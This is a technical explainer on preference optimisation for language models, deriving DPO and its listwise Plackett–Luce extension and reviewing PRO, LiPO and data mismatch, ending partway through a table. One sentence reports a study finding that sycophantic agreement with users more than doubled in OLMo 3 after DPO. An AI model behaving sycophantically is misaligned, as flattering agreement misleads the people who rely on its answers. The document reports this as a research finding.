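# Listwise and distributionally robust preference optimisation for language models

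## Background: learning from comparisons and direct preference optimisation

Preference optimisation trains a language model on judgements about which of several responses to a prompt is better. It usually follows pretraining on a large body of text and supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers. Developers use comparisons because people usually find it easier to pick the better of two answers than to write a good one, and because nobody has a formula for a good answer. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the best-known method that does not need reinforcement learning, uses pairs of one chosen and one rejected response.

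Two lines of research extend DPO. Listwise methods learn from a ranking of several responses at once. Distributionally robust methods train against the worst-case preference distribution within a set distance of the training data. Both reuse the DPO derivation almost unchanged, so this section gives it in full.

### Where the comparisons come from

A team collects prompts, samples several responses to each from one or more models, and asks a judge to compare them. The judge may be a person, a large language model with grading instructions, or a separate reward model, which gives each response a numerical score for quality.

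OpenAI's InstructGPT set the pattern for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes three steps, for which OpenAI hired about 40 contractors as labellers. OpenAI first fine-tuned GPT-3 on example answers to about 13,000 prompts. It then had the labellers rank model outputs for 33,000 prompts and fitted a reward model to their rankings. Finally, it used reinforcement learning on 31,000 prompts to train the model to produce responses that the reward model scored highly.

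In the middle step, labellers ranked between $K = 4$ and $K = 9$ responses to each prompt. OpenAI then split each ranking into its $K(K-1)/2$ pairs, which gives 6 pairs for a list of four and 36 for a list of nine. When OpenAI shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted after a single pass because pairs from the same list are highly correlated. Keeping all the pairs from a list in one training batch prevented the overfitting. It also took less compute, since each response then needed only one pass through the model.

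Other datasets also start from lists. In *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023), more than 13,500 volunteers wrote and graded 161,443 messages, and ranked two or more replies to the same message. The team merged conflicting rankings with a variant of Tideman's method, a voting rule that combines many rankings into one. *UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4 instead of people to judge replies. Four models, drawn at random from a pool of 17, answered each of 63,967 prompts, and GPT-4 scored the four answers together, from 1 to 5, on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. This yields 340,025 pairs. Four answers can form six pairs, which would make 383,802 across all prompts, and ties probably account for the difference.

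Most users of UltraFeedback never see those pairs. Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023), in *Zephyr*, kept one pair per prompt, with the response that had the highest mean score as "chosen" and one of the other three, picked at random, as "rejected". They picked at random instead of taking the lowest-scored response because this gave more variety and a harder training task. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) still uses this reduced version, with 61,100 pairs for training and 2,000 for testing. Lambert (2026), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, calls reducing graded judgements to chosen and rejected the most common practice.

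Some newer datasets do not derive their pairs from a longer ranking. Part of the preference data for OLMo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, pairs a response from a 32-billion-parameter model with one from a 0.6-billion-parameter model. The larger model's response is labelled as the better one without anyone comparing the two texts.

### The Bradley–Terry model and the reward objective

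To learn from comparisons one needs a rule that links them to quality. The usual choice is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives every response $y$ to a prompt $x$ a hidden reward $r(x, y)$ and sets the probability that $y_1$ beats $y_2$ at

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big),$$

where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the sigmoid. Equal rewards give a coin toss, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%.

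InstructGPT's labellers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. If every pair had the same reward gap and labellers chose independently, each would have to pick the better response about 84% of the time to produce this level of agreement, which corresponds to a gap of about 1.6. Real pairs vary, and some are so close that even careful labellers would disagree.

The probability that one response is preferred to another depends only on the difference between their rewards, so adding the same amount to the rewards of all responses to a prompt doesn't change it. The DPO derivation relies on this property.

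Given pairs of a preferred response $y_w$ and a dispreferred one $y_l$, one fits a reward model by maximum likelihood, that is, by minimising $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$ averaged over the data. The policy $\pi$, the language model in training, then has to earn a high reward without straying far from a fixed earlier version of itself, the reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big),$$

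averaged over prompts. The KL divergence is the expected value of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ under $\pi$, and $\beta$ sets the price of moving away. The penalty is there for a reason: the reward model is accurate only near the kind of text it learned from, and a policy free to chase its score tends to collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

### The derivation of DPO

RLHF solves this problem by trial and error, sampling responses and reinforcing the ones that score well. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) showed in *Direct Preference Optimization* that training can skip both the reward model and the reinforcement learning, because the objective has a closed-form solution.

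Take one prompt. Both terms are expectations over the policy's own responses, so they combine into $\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[\,r(x,y) - \beta \log(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x))\,]$. Dividing by $-\beta$ turns the maximisation into the minimisation of

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} - \frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right].$$

Now define a normalising constant and a candidate policy:

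$$Z(x) = \sum_{y} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad \pi^{\star}(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

With these definitions, the quantity to minimise equals $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^{\star}) - \log Z(x)$. Since $\log Z(x)$ does not depend on $\pi$, only the KL term matters, and it is never negative and reaches zero only when $\pi = \pi^{\star}$. The optimum is therefore $\pi^{\star}$, which is the reference policy with each response reweighted by the exponential of its reward.

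For example, suppose a prompt has three possible responses, with reference probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and rewards 0, 1 and 2. At $\beta = 1$ the weights are 0.5, 0.815 and 1.478, which sum to $Z = 2.793$, so the optimal probabilities are 0.179, 0.292 and 0.529. At $\beta = 0.5$ the third response's probability rises to 0.80.

For a real model $Z(x)$ is out of reach, because it sums over every text the model could produce. DPO gets rid of it by reading the solution backwards. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

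$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^{\star}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

The troublesome term, $\beta \log Z(x)$, depends only on the prompt. When this expression is substituted into the Bradley–Terry model, the term appears once for $y_w$ and once for $y_l$ with opposite signs, so it cancels. In the toy case at $\beta = 1$, the log-ratios are −1.027, −0.027 and 0.973. Each is 1.027 below the true reward, so the gaps between the log-ratios equal the gaps between the rewards.

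What remains is the implicit score,

$$g(x,y) = \beta\,\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big],$$

where $\theta$ stands for the parameters of the policy. It measures how much more likely the policy makes a response than the reference policy did, and DPO treats it as the reward. Maximum likelihood on the pairs then gives the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\big[\log \sigma\big(g(x,y_w) - g(x,y_l)\big)\big].$$

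This is ordinary logistic regression on score differences. Rafailov and colleagues also proved that, under mild assumptions, the substitution loses no generality, because for any reward function there is a policy whose log-ratio represents it up to a term that depends only on the prompt.

At the start of training the policy and the reference policy are identical, every score is zero, and each pair has loss $\log 2 = 0.693$. Once the preferred response leads by 2, the loss is 0.127. If it trails by 2, the loss is 2.127. The gradient follows the same pattern:

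$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\, \mathbb{E}\Big[\sigma\big(g(x,y_l) - g(x,y_w)\big)\big(\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big)\Big].$$

Each step pushes the probability of $y_w$ up and that of $y_l$ down, with a weight of 0.88 for the pair in which $y_w$ trails by 2 and 0.12 for the pair in which it leads by 2. When Rafailov and colleagues removed this weight, the model could degenerate. But the loss constrains only the difference between the two responses, so both probabilities can fall. Lambert notes that in practice they often do, with the rejected one falling further, and that nobody is quite sure where the freed probability goes.

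### DPO's place in training today

Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on sentiment control, summarisation and dialogue, using models of up to 6 billion parameters, and found it at least as good as reinforcement learning with a reward model. Zephyr brought it into wide use later in 2023. In the November 2026 version of the textbook, Lambert puts DPO and its relatives "a hair behind" reinforcement learning but still recommends that most practitioners start with them because they are cheap and simple. In the newest large recipes he describes, most of the effort goes into reinforcement learning and distillation, where one model learns from the outputs of several specialised ones.

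Developers who still use DPO tend to make it a middle stage of training. The OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 recipes run supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) examines both recipes and reports that, in the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3, the rate of sycophantic agreement with the user more than doubled after DPO and stayed high through the reinforcement learning that followed. *Limite 1B* (2026), the technical report on a new small model, describes a single pass of DPO over about 18,000 pairs, with scores averaged over the length of the response, before further fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. For reasoning and agent work with checkable rewards, developers often skip preference tuning, according to *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to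 this kind of training. DPO is therefore mainly a tool for qualities that people disagree about and no program can check, such as tone or helpfulness.

### What a pair leaves out

Wu, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization*, point out that many preference datasets are naturally lists, and that a full ranking carries strictly more information than any single pair from it. A ranking of four responses identifies one of 24 possible orders, while a single pair from that ranking only narrows the possibilities to 12.

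InstructGPT's approach of training on all six pairs already recovers the whole order, but a pairwise loss still treats each pair separately. Without added weights, it penalises an error in ordering the best two responses as much as an equally large error in ordering the worst two. A listwise loss makes the contribution of each response depend on the others in its list. The most direct version replaces Bradley–Terry with its extension to rankings, the Plackett–Luce model, and the normalising constant cancels there too.

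The value of the extra ordering information in a ranking depends on its reliability. When labellers agree on about 73% of pairs, the lower half of a nine-item ranking may be fairly noisy.

### When the data stop matching

DPO fits a fixed set of comparisons, and its loss doesn't account for the preferences of anyone outside that set. Suppose 80% of the people who labelled a pair preferred response A to response B. With enough labels, DPO converges to the score gap that reproduces this share, $\log(0.8/0.2) = 1.39$, and its average loss is 0.50. If only 30% of a later population prefers A, the same policy's average loss on that population is 1.19. An untrained policy, which scores A and B equally, would have a loss of 0.69 on both populations.

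The model's outputs change more than one would expect from these losses. The score is $\beta$ times a log-ratio, so a gap of 1.39 at $\beta = 0.1$, the value Tunstall and colleagues used, means a log-ratio gap of 13.9. If the reference policy produced A and B equally often, the trained policy produces A about a million times as often as B, even though one labeller in five preferred B. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) explains more generally that DPO assumes everyone shares the same preferences, and that this skews the model towards the majority.

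Such mismatches are easy to find. A small number of very active volunteers wrote a large share of the OpenAssistant data, and the contributors who answered a survey were overwhelmingly male. InstructGPT's prompts were more than 96% English. To check whether its results depended on the particular labellers, OpenAI hired a second group who had produced no training data. Labellers in this group agreed with one another 77.3% of the time, slightly more than those in the first group. This is only partly reassuring, because both groups came from the same vendors.

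Preference labels can also be wrong even when the annotators and prompts stay the same. Wu and colleagues list the usual causes as inconsistent annotators, near-ties, coarse rating scales, and errors in the reward model when one is used for ranking. They observe that earlier robust methods mostly guard against changes in which prompts or pairs appear, which does not directly protect against a wrong order in a list already in the training data.

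## The Plackett–Luce model and the listwise version of DPO

The Plackett–Luce model uses rewards to assign a probability to a whole ranking, as the Bradley–Terry model does for a pair. Rafailov and colleagues derived a listwise loss from it in an appendix to the original DPO paper. In their sentiment experiment, however, they sampled four responses to each of 25,000 prompts and split each list into six pairs. OpenAI also split rankings into pairs for InstructGPT. Splitting is still the main alternative to a listwise loss, and the two methods differ less than one might expect.

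### A ranking as a series of choices

Picture a judge with $K$ responses to one prompt. The judge picks the best one and sets it aside, then picks the best of the rest, and goes on until one response is left. At each step, the chance of picking a response is proportional to the exponential of its reward. If we number the responses so that the recorded ranking is $y_1 \succ y_2 \succ \dots \succ y_K$, its probability is

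$$P(y_1 \succ \dots \succ y_K \mid x) = \prod_{k=1}^{K} \frac{e^{r(x,y_k)}}{\sum_{j=k}^{K} e^{r(x,y_j)}}.$$

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes each factor as a softmax over the responses still in the pool. The denominator shrinks as responses are removed, and the last factor is always 1 because only one response remains.

Luce published the model in 1959 and Plackett in 1975. *Preference Models assume Proportional Hazards of Utilities* (2025) connects it to survival analysis. Suppose each response arrives after a random waiting time, and at every moment its chance of arriving next is proportional to $e^{r}$. The order of arrival then follows Plackett–Luce. Proportional-hazards models in medicine likewise assume that the ratio of two patients' risks stays constant over time.

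The model is also consistent across lists of different lengths. If one deletes some responses from a ranking, the order of the others still follows Plackett–Luce with the same rewards. The order of any two responses in a list therefore follows Bradley–Terry.

### The listwise loss

To get from rewards to a policy, substitute $r(x,y) = g(x,y) + \beta \log Z(x)$, the expression from the DPO derivation. Then $e^{r(x,y)} = Z(x)^{\beta}\, e^{g(x,y)}$. At stage $k$ the numerator has the factor $Z(x)^{\beta}$, and so does each of the $K-k+1$ terms in the denominator, so it cancels at every stage. This works only because all the responses in the list answer the same prompt. The negative log-likelihood is

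$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{PL}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=1}^{K-1}\Big(g(x,y_k) - \log \sum_{j=k}^{K} e^{g(x,y_j)}\Big)\right].$$

Wu and colleagues call this PL-DPO. With $K=2$, only one term is left, $-\log\big(e^{g(x,y_1)}/(e^{g(x,y_1)}+e^{g(x,y_2)})\big)$. This equals $-\log\sigma(g(x,y_1)-g(x,y_2))$, the ordinary DPO loss. PL-DPO needs one log-probability per response from the policy and one from the reference policy, the same as splitting the list into pairs, if all the pairs share a batch.

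At the start of training, every score is zero and all $K!$ rankings are equally likely, so the loss is $\log K!$, or 1.79 for three responses, 3.18 for four and 12.80 for nine. Longer lists therefore get more weight in a dataset of mixed lengths, unless the trainer normalises the loss.

The loss is also used outside text-only chat. *Learning to Rank Caption Chains for Video-Text Alignment* (2026) applies it to ranked chains of video captions.

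### A worked example

Let responses A, B and C have scores 2, 1 and 0. Their exponentials are 7.389, 2.718 and 1, which sum to 11.107. The judge picks A first with probability $7.389/11.107 = 0.665$, and then B over C with probability $2.718/3.718 = 0.731$. The ranking A, B, C therefore has probability $0.665 \times 0.731 = 0.486$ and loss 0.721. The table lists all six rankings, and its last column gives the total DPO loss of the three pairs for comparison.

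| Ranking | First choice | Second choice | Probability | Listwise loss | Sum of pair losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.665 | 0.731 | 0.486 | 0.721 | 0.753 |
| B, A, C | 0.245 | 0.881 | 0.216 | 1.535 | 1.753 |
| A, C, B | 0.665 | 0.269 | 0.179 | 1.721 | 1.753 |
| C, A, B | 0.090 | 0.731 | 0.066 | 2.721 | 3.753 |
| B, C, A | 0.245 | 0.119 | 0.029 | 3.535 | 3.753 |
| C, B, A | 0.090 | 0.269 | 0.024 | 3.721 | 4.753 |

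The pairwise loss is the same for B, A, C and A, C, B, since each has one adjacent pair in the wrong order by a gap of 1. The listwise loss is lower for B, A, C, where the policy confuses the top two responses, than for A, C, B, where it confuses the bottom two. The difference is larger between C, A, B and B, C, A. The first has the lower loss because it requires only one unlikely choice, the judge picking C at the start, while the second requires the judge to pass over A twice.

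The plain Plackett–Luce loss does not put extra emphasis on the top of the list, where accuracy matters most to users. Methods such as LiPO add that emphasis by weighting each pair by its effect on a ranking metric.

### The gradient

Write $p_k(j) = e^{g(x,y_j)} / \sum_{l \ge k} e^{g(x,y_l)}$ for the probability that the policy's scores give to choosing $y_j$ at stage $k$. Then

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{PL}} = -\beta\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=1}^{K-1}\sum_{j=k+1}^{K} p_k(j)\,\big(\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_k \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_j \mid x)\big)\right].$$

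At each stage, training raises the response that the judge chose and lowers every response still in the pool, each in proportion to the probability of winning that the policy assigns it. At $K=2$ the only weight is $p_1(2) = \sigma(g(x,y_2)-g(x,y_1))$, the weight in DPO.

The gradient of a pairwise loss on the same list contains the same differences of gradients, but weights each one by $\sigma(g(x,y_j)-g(x,y_k))$. This weight is never smaller than the listwise one, because its denominator contains only the terms for $y_j$ and $y_k$. For the ranking A, B, C in the example, the pair A–B has weight 0.245 in the listwise loss and 0.269 in the pairwise loss, and the pair A–C has 0.090 and 0.119. The pair B–C has 0.269 in both, because only B and C remain in the pool at that stage. The listwise loss is therefore quite close to a pairwise loss that reduces each pair's weight to account for the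 other responses still in the pool.

Summing the weights on each response gives the net push on its score. At the start of training, when all scores are zero, the listwise loss pushes A's score up by 0.67 and B's up by 0.17, and pushes C's down by 0.83. The pairwise loss pushes A's up by 1 and C's down by 1, with no net push on B's. The listwise loss therefore pushes hardest on C, the worst response, because it loses at every stage. DPO's known tendency to lower the probability of rejected text probably carries over to the listwise loss, but the formula doesn't determine how strongly.

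### What a full ranking adds to its pairs

Splitting a ranking into all its pairs keeps the full order but gets the probabilities wrong. Three separate comparisons have eight possible outcomes, and two of them are cycles, such as A over B, B over C and C over A. Treating the three pairs in the example as independent gives each cycle a probability of 0.064, so almost 13% of the probability goes to outcomes that no ranking can produce.

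The pairs also overlap, because once a judge has put A above B and B above C, the order of A and C follows. Under the Plackett–Luce model, when all true rewards are equal, a ranking of $K$ responses carries as much statistical information as $2(K - H_K)$ separate comparisons of random pairs, where $H_K = 1 + \tfrac12 + \dots + \tfrac1K$. A list of four is therefore equivalent to 3.8 comparisons, though splitting it produces 6 pairs, and a list of nine is equivalent to 12.3, though splitting it produces 36. Keeping only one pair from each list of four, as the Zephyr team did with UltraFeedback, discards about three quarters of the information.

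The choice of pair also matters. Under Plackett–Luce, pairing the best response with a random other, as the Zephyr team did, preserves the Bradley–Terry model. A comes first with probability 0.665 and C with probability 0.090, and the log of that ratio is 2, their true gap. If the team had paired the best response with the worst, A and C would be paired only when the ranking was A, B, C or C, B, A. These rankings have probabilities 0.486 and 0.024, so DPO would learn a gap of 3 instead of 2. A loss on the full ranking avoids this problem because it doesn't require selecting a pair.

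These counts assume that the Plackett–Luce model is correct. In *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, Wang, Liu and Jin (2023) use the fact that, under this model, comparisons between pairs with no response in common are independent, so one ranking of $K$ items gives $\lfloor K/2 \rfloor$ independent comparisons. They warn that this may be an artefact of the model. By the same logic, ranking a list of four copies of A and four copies of B would give four independent comparisons of A against B, which no real evaluator would provide.

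### Estimating rewards from rankings or from split pairs

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, compared the two approaches for reward models. They assume that the reward is linear, $r(x,y) = \theta^{\top}\phi(x,y)$, where $\phi$ is a known vector of $d$ features with length at most $L$ and $\theta$ has length at most $B$. They also assume that the $n$ lists are independent and that the rankings follow Plackett–Luce. Write $\phi_{ik}$ for the features of the response at rank $k$ in list $i$. Maximum likelihood on the rankings gives

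$$\hat\theta_K = \arg\min_\theta\; -\frac1n \sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \log \frac{e^{\theta^\top \phi_{ik}}}{\sum_{j=k}^{K} e^{\theta^\top \phi_{ij}}},$$

and splitting each ranking into its $K(K-1)/2$ pairs gives

$$\hat\theta_2 = \arg\min_\theta\; -\frac1n \sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j<k} \log \sigma\big(\theta^\top(\phi_{ij} - \phi_{ik})\big).$$

They measure the error of an estimate in a norm $\|\cdot\|_\Sigma$, which amounts to the root-mean-square error in the predicted reward gaps over all the pairs in the data. When the data cover every direction in feature space, the bounds simplify to the following, each with probability at least $1-\delta$ and with $C$ a constant:

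$$\|\hat\theta_K - \theta^\star\|_\Sigma \le C\,\frac{K^2}{e^{-4LB}}\sqrt{\frac{d + \log(1/\delta)}{n}}, \qquad \|\hat\theta_2 - \theta^\star\|_\Sigma \le C\,\big(2 + e^{-2LB} + e^{2LB}\big)\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{n}}.$$

Both estimates converge to the true reward, and four times as many lists halve the bound on the error. The bound for rankings has an extra factor of $K^2$, or 81 for a list of nine, which would favour splitting, but Zhu and colleagues attribute this factor to a loose proof.

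Splitting a ranking into pairs works, even though it multiplies the probabilities of dependent events as if they were independent, because each pair taken alone follows Bradley–Terry. In the table above, for example, A comes before B in three of the rankings, with probabilities 0.486, 0.179 and 0.066, which sum to 0.731, or $\sigma(1)$. The expected gradient of each pair's loss is therefore zero at the true reward. The expected gradient of the total loss is also zero there, because the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values even when the terms are dependent. The loss is convex, so the true reward is its minimum. Dependence between the pairs affects only how widely the estimate scatters around that minimum.

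That scatter is where the full likelihood wins. For large $n$, no well-behaved estimator has a lower variance than maximum likelihood under the correct model, and splitting has a higher one. Zhu and colleagues derive both variances, and when all true rewards are equal their ratio reduces to

$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(\hat\theta_2)}{\operatorname{Var}(\hat\theta_K)} = \frac{4(K+1)}{3K}\cdot\frac{K - H_K}{K-1}.$$

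Splitting raises the variance by about 4% for lists of three, 6% for lists of four and 14% for lists of nine, and never by more than a third. In simulations with three random features and 10 to 500 lists, Zhu and colleagues also found that the full likelihood gave a smaller error, and that the gap was wider at $K=9$ than at $K=4$. Needing 6% fewer labels saves a meaningful amount of money in a large project, but an annotation guideline that makes labellers slightly more consistent could easily be worth more.

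The result extends to DPO if the policy is log-linear, because its implicit scores are then linear in the features up to a term that depends only on the prompt. This is a simplified case, and the result is only a guide for full language models.

A small error over the pairs in the data also does not guarantee a good policy. Zhu and colleagues construct a case with four responses in which all but one of the comparisons are between the same two. A policy that picks the response with the highest estimated reward then loses at least 0.1 in expected reward, however many comparisons there are. The remedy is to lower the estimated reward of responses that the data rarely cover, and they regard the penalty for moving away from the reference policy as a rough version of this. Listwise DPO includes that penalty through its implicit score.

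According to Lambert, the early Starling models, with 7 and 34 billion parameters, used a $K$-wise loss of this kind for their reward model.

### Preference Ranking Optimization

*Preference Ranking Optimization for Human Alignment* (Song, Yu and colleagues, 2023) introduced the best-known early method for training a policy directly on rankings. The method contrasts the best response with all the others, then drops it and repeats the contrast with the next best, continuing down the list. This gives the Plackett–Luce formula, though Song, Yu and colleagues did not start from that model and noted the resemblance only afterwards.

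*Follow the Winners* (2026) groups PRO with LiPO as methods that use the Plackett–Luce likelihood directly on the policy. That is right about its skeleton, but the loss that Song and colleagues trained with differs from listwise DPO in several ways. The score of a response is its average log-probability per token,

$$s(x,y) = \frac{1}{|y|}\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x),$$

with no reference policy. In its place, PRO adds an ordinary supervised loss on the top response, with weight $0.05(K-1)^2$, to keep the text fluent. Finally, PRO scales the scores by gaps in reward. If $\Delta_{ki}$ is the amount by which a reward model prefers $y_k$ to $y_i$, the ranking part of the loss is

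$$-\sum_{k=1}^{K-1}\log\frac{e^{\Delta_{kK}\, s(x,y_k)}}{e^{\Delta_{kK}\, s(x,y_k)} + \sum_{i>k} e^{\Delta_{ki}\, s(x,y_i)}}.$$

Song and colleagues write the scaling as division by a "temperature" of $1/\Delta$. The scaling is meant to penalise near-ties lightly and large errors heavily. With two responses it works as intended, because both scores have the same multiplier and the loss becomes $-\log\sigma(\Delta_{12}(s(x,y_1)-s(x,y_2)))$.

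In longer lists the multipliers differ, and the formula is no longer a Plackett–Luce probability. Suppose three responses all have an average log-probability of −1, and the best one's reward exceeds the other two by 1 and 3. Plackett–Luce gives the best response a probability of 0.33 of coming first, while PRO's formula gives 0.11. PRO's value also changes if all three log-probabilities rise by the same amount, whereas the Plackett–Luce loss depends only on their differences.

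Song and colleagues tested PRO by training LLaMA-7B on HH-RLHF, a set of human comparisons of pairs of dialogues. To get longer lists, they added responses from Alpaca-7B or ChatGPT and used a reward model to rank the responses. A second reward model scored the results from 0 to 100.

| Training data | Supervised fine-tuning on the best response | DPO | PRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original pairs | 48.83 | 52.75 | 55.35 |
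| Lists of three, with Alpaca | 57.66 | 59.27 | 58.72 |
| Lists of three, with ChatGPT | 63.83 | 64.10 | 67.97 |

PRO beat DPO on two of the three datasets and lost narrowly on the third. Its clear win on the original pairs can't come from listwise learning, because a list of two is just a pair. Most of the rise from the first row to the last probably comes from better text in the lists, because plain fine-tuning on the best response gained 15 points when ChatGPT's answers were added to the data, more than PRO's 12.6.

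The ablations test the value of the ranking more directly. When Song and colleagues kept only the first stage of the loss, which compares the best response with the rest, PRO's score fell from 58.72 to 58.11 on the Alpaca lists and from 67.97 to 67.75 on the ChatGPT lists. Ordering the lower two responses therefore added at most 0.6 points. In a list of three, this ordering involves only one comparison, so longer lists might benefit more. When they extended the lists to five responses, results mostly improved. A second and third response from Alpaca added little, though, while more responses from ChatGPT kept helping. At length four, one response each from Alpaca and the weaker model Curie worked better than two from Alpaca. The quality and variety of the responses seem to have mattered at least as much as the length of the list.

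Another ablation, relevant to listwise losses in general, removed both the supervised loss and the reward scaling, leaving a bare Plackett–Luce likelihood on average log-probabilities. The resulting model scored 32.33 on the Alpaca lists, below the 38.94 of LLaMA with no fine-tuning, and its text had almost no overlap with the reference answers. Removing only one of the two did far less harm. Song and colleagues suggest that both keep training from penalising acceptable responses too severely. In listwise DPO, the reference policy and $\beta$ offer some similar protection.

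Human judges rated PRO less favourably than the reward model did. Three annotators compared PRO's output with the human-preferred responses in the original data. They favoured PRO in 22.5% of cases and the original response in 21.25%, and called the rest ties. GPT-4 favoured PRO by 55% to 41%. The human result is nearly a draw, though Song and colleagues read both results as support for PRO. The round percentages also suggest that the human evaluation used only about 20 examples for each of the four subsets.

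PRO was soon used in industry, for example in *Large Language Model based Long-tail Query Rewriting in Taobao Search* (2023). PRO's own results are now dated, since the base model is from early 2023. Their comparison with DPO also changes the reference policy, the length normalisation and the reward scaling, so it cannot isolate the effect of the listwise part. *Permutative Preference Alignment from Listwise Ranking of Human Judgments* (2024) compares several listwise losses. The Plackett–Luce likelihood averaged 79.35 over four evaluations, while two losses built on a ranking metric averaged 77.50 and 80.85.

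### Where the model's assumptions fail

Under Plackett–Luce, the odds that $y_i$ ranks above $y_j$ are $e^{r(x,y_i)-r(x,y_j)}$, whatever else is in the list. This assumption fails when the list contains near-duplicates, which are common when several responses are sampled from one language model. Suppose people are evenly split between answers A and B, and the list also contains A′, a paraphrase of A. Plackett–Luce gives each of the three a one-in-three chance of coming first, so B's chance falls from a half to a third because A appears twice. It also places B between A and A′ in a third of all rankings, though a sensible judge would almost never put it there.

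The model also requires a strict order. If ties explain the pairs missing from UltraFeedback, about 11% of its possible pairs are ties, an average of 0.7 per list of four. A trainer must then break the ties at random, which adds noise, or drop the lists that contain them. For pairs, *TODO* (2024) extends preference learning to ties, building on Rao and Kupper's 1967 model. For lists, one can add up the probabilities of all the strict orders consistent with the label. For recommender systems, *Mult-DPO* (2026) derives such a marginal likelihood and a multinomial surrogate for it.

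A ranking also discards the size of the differences between responses. Grades of 5, 4.9 and 1 produce the same ranking as grades of 5, 2 and 1, so the loss treats them identically. This would not matter with many rankings of the same responses, because close responses would often swap places and the model would learn that the gap is small. But most datasets have only one ranking per prompt, so the policy has to learn which responses are close from similar prompts, if at all. PRO's reward scaling was an early attempt to restore the sizes of the differences.

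The Plackett–Luce model also assumes that the judge is equally careful at every stage, since it uses the same rewards for the first choice and the last. Real labellers may well choose the best answer carefully and rush the order at the bottom of a long list. Zhu and colleagues cite a recommendation to ask people to rank no more than seven options, and OpenAI's labellers ranked up to nine. Top-$k$ models deal with this by ignoring the order below some rank. Mallows models drop the sequence of choices and instead measure how far a ranking is from a central one.

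The most serious failure occurs when people disagree. Suppose half the population scores A, B and C at 2, 1 and 0, and the other half at 0, 1 and 2. Each half follows Plackett–Luce exactly. In the whole population every pair splits 50–50, yet A and C each come first 38% of the time and B only 24%, because neither half scores B highest. No single set of scores can reproduce both the even pairwise splits and these first-place rates. Fitting the pairs gives three equal scores, which predict that B comes first 33% of the time. Fitting the full rankings gives B a small lead of about 0.11 and predicts 36%, which is even further from the actual 24%. The two estimators that Zhu and colleagues compared converge to the same scores only when the model is correct, and the statistical advantage of the full likelihood also depends on the model being correct.

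Cai and Zheng (2026), in *Asymptotic Universal Alignment*, describe a population as a mixture of Plackett–Luce models, each with its own reward. They argue that any single scalar reward misses part of the diversity in people's preferences, especially when the preferences are not transitive. Wang and colleagues cite experiments going back to 1969 in which people's choices formed cycles. Ranking data can hide such cycles, because a judge who must put A, B and C in one order cannot report them.

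## Weighting pairs by their effect on a ranking metric

The Plackett–Luce loss does not account for how much better one response is than the next, and it gives no extra weight to the top of the list. Search engine researchers have worked on both problems since the early 2000s in a field called learning to rank, which trains models to sort the documents that match a query from most to least useful. *LiPO* (Liu, Qin and colleagues, 2024) applied the field's methods to language models and found that a weighted version of DPO worked best among the losses it tried.

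### Preference optimisation as a ranking problem

The prompt corresponds to the query, the $K$ responses to the documents, and the implicit score $g_i = g(x,y_i)$ to the relevance that the model assigns to response $i$. Each response also has a label $\psi_i$ between 0 and 1 for its actual quality. Liu and colleagues computed these labels with a reward model that compares two responses at a time. A response's label is its average probability of winning against the responses in its list, itself included, so the labels in a list average about 0.5.

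In these terms, most preference losses are ranking losses that search researchers had already studied.

| Ranking loss | Loss on one list | Preference method |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error | $\sum_k (\psi_k - g_k)^2$ | – |
| Sigmoid cross-entropy | $-\sum_k \big[\psi_k \log\sigma(g_k) + (1-\psi_k)\log(1-\sigma(g_k))\big]$ | – |
| Softmax cross-entropy | $-\sum_k \frac{\psi_k}{\sum_j \psi_j}\log\frac{e^{g_k}}{\sum_j e^{g_j}}$ | NCE |
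| Pairwise hinge | $\sum_{\psi_i>\psi_j}\max(0,\,1-(g_i-g_j))$ | SLiC |
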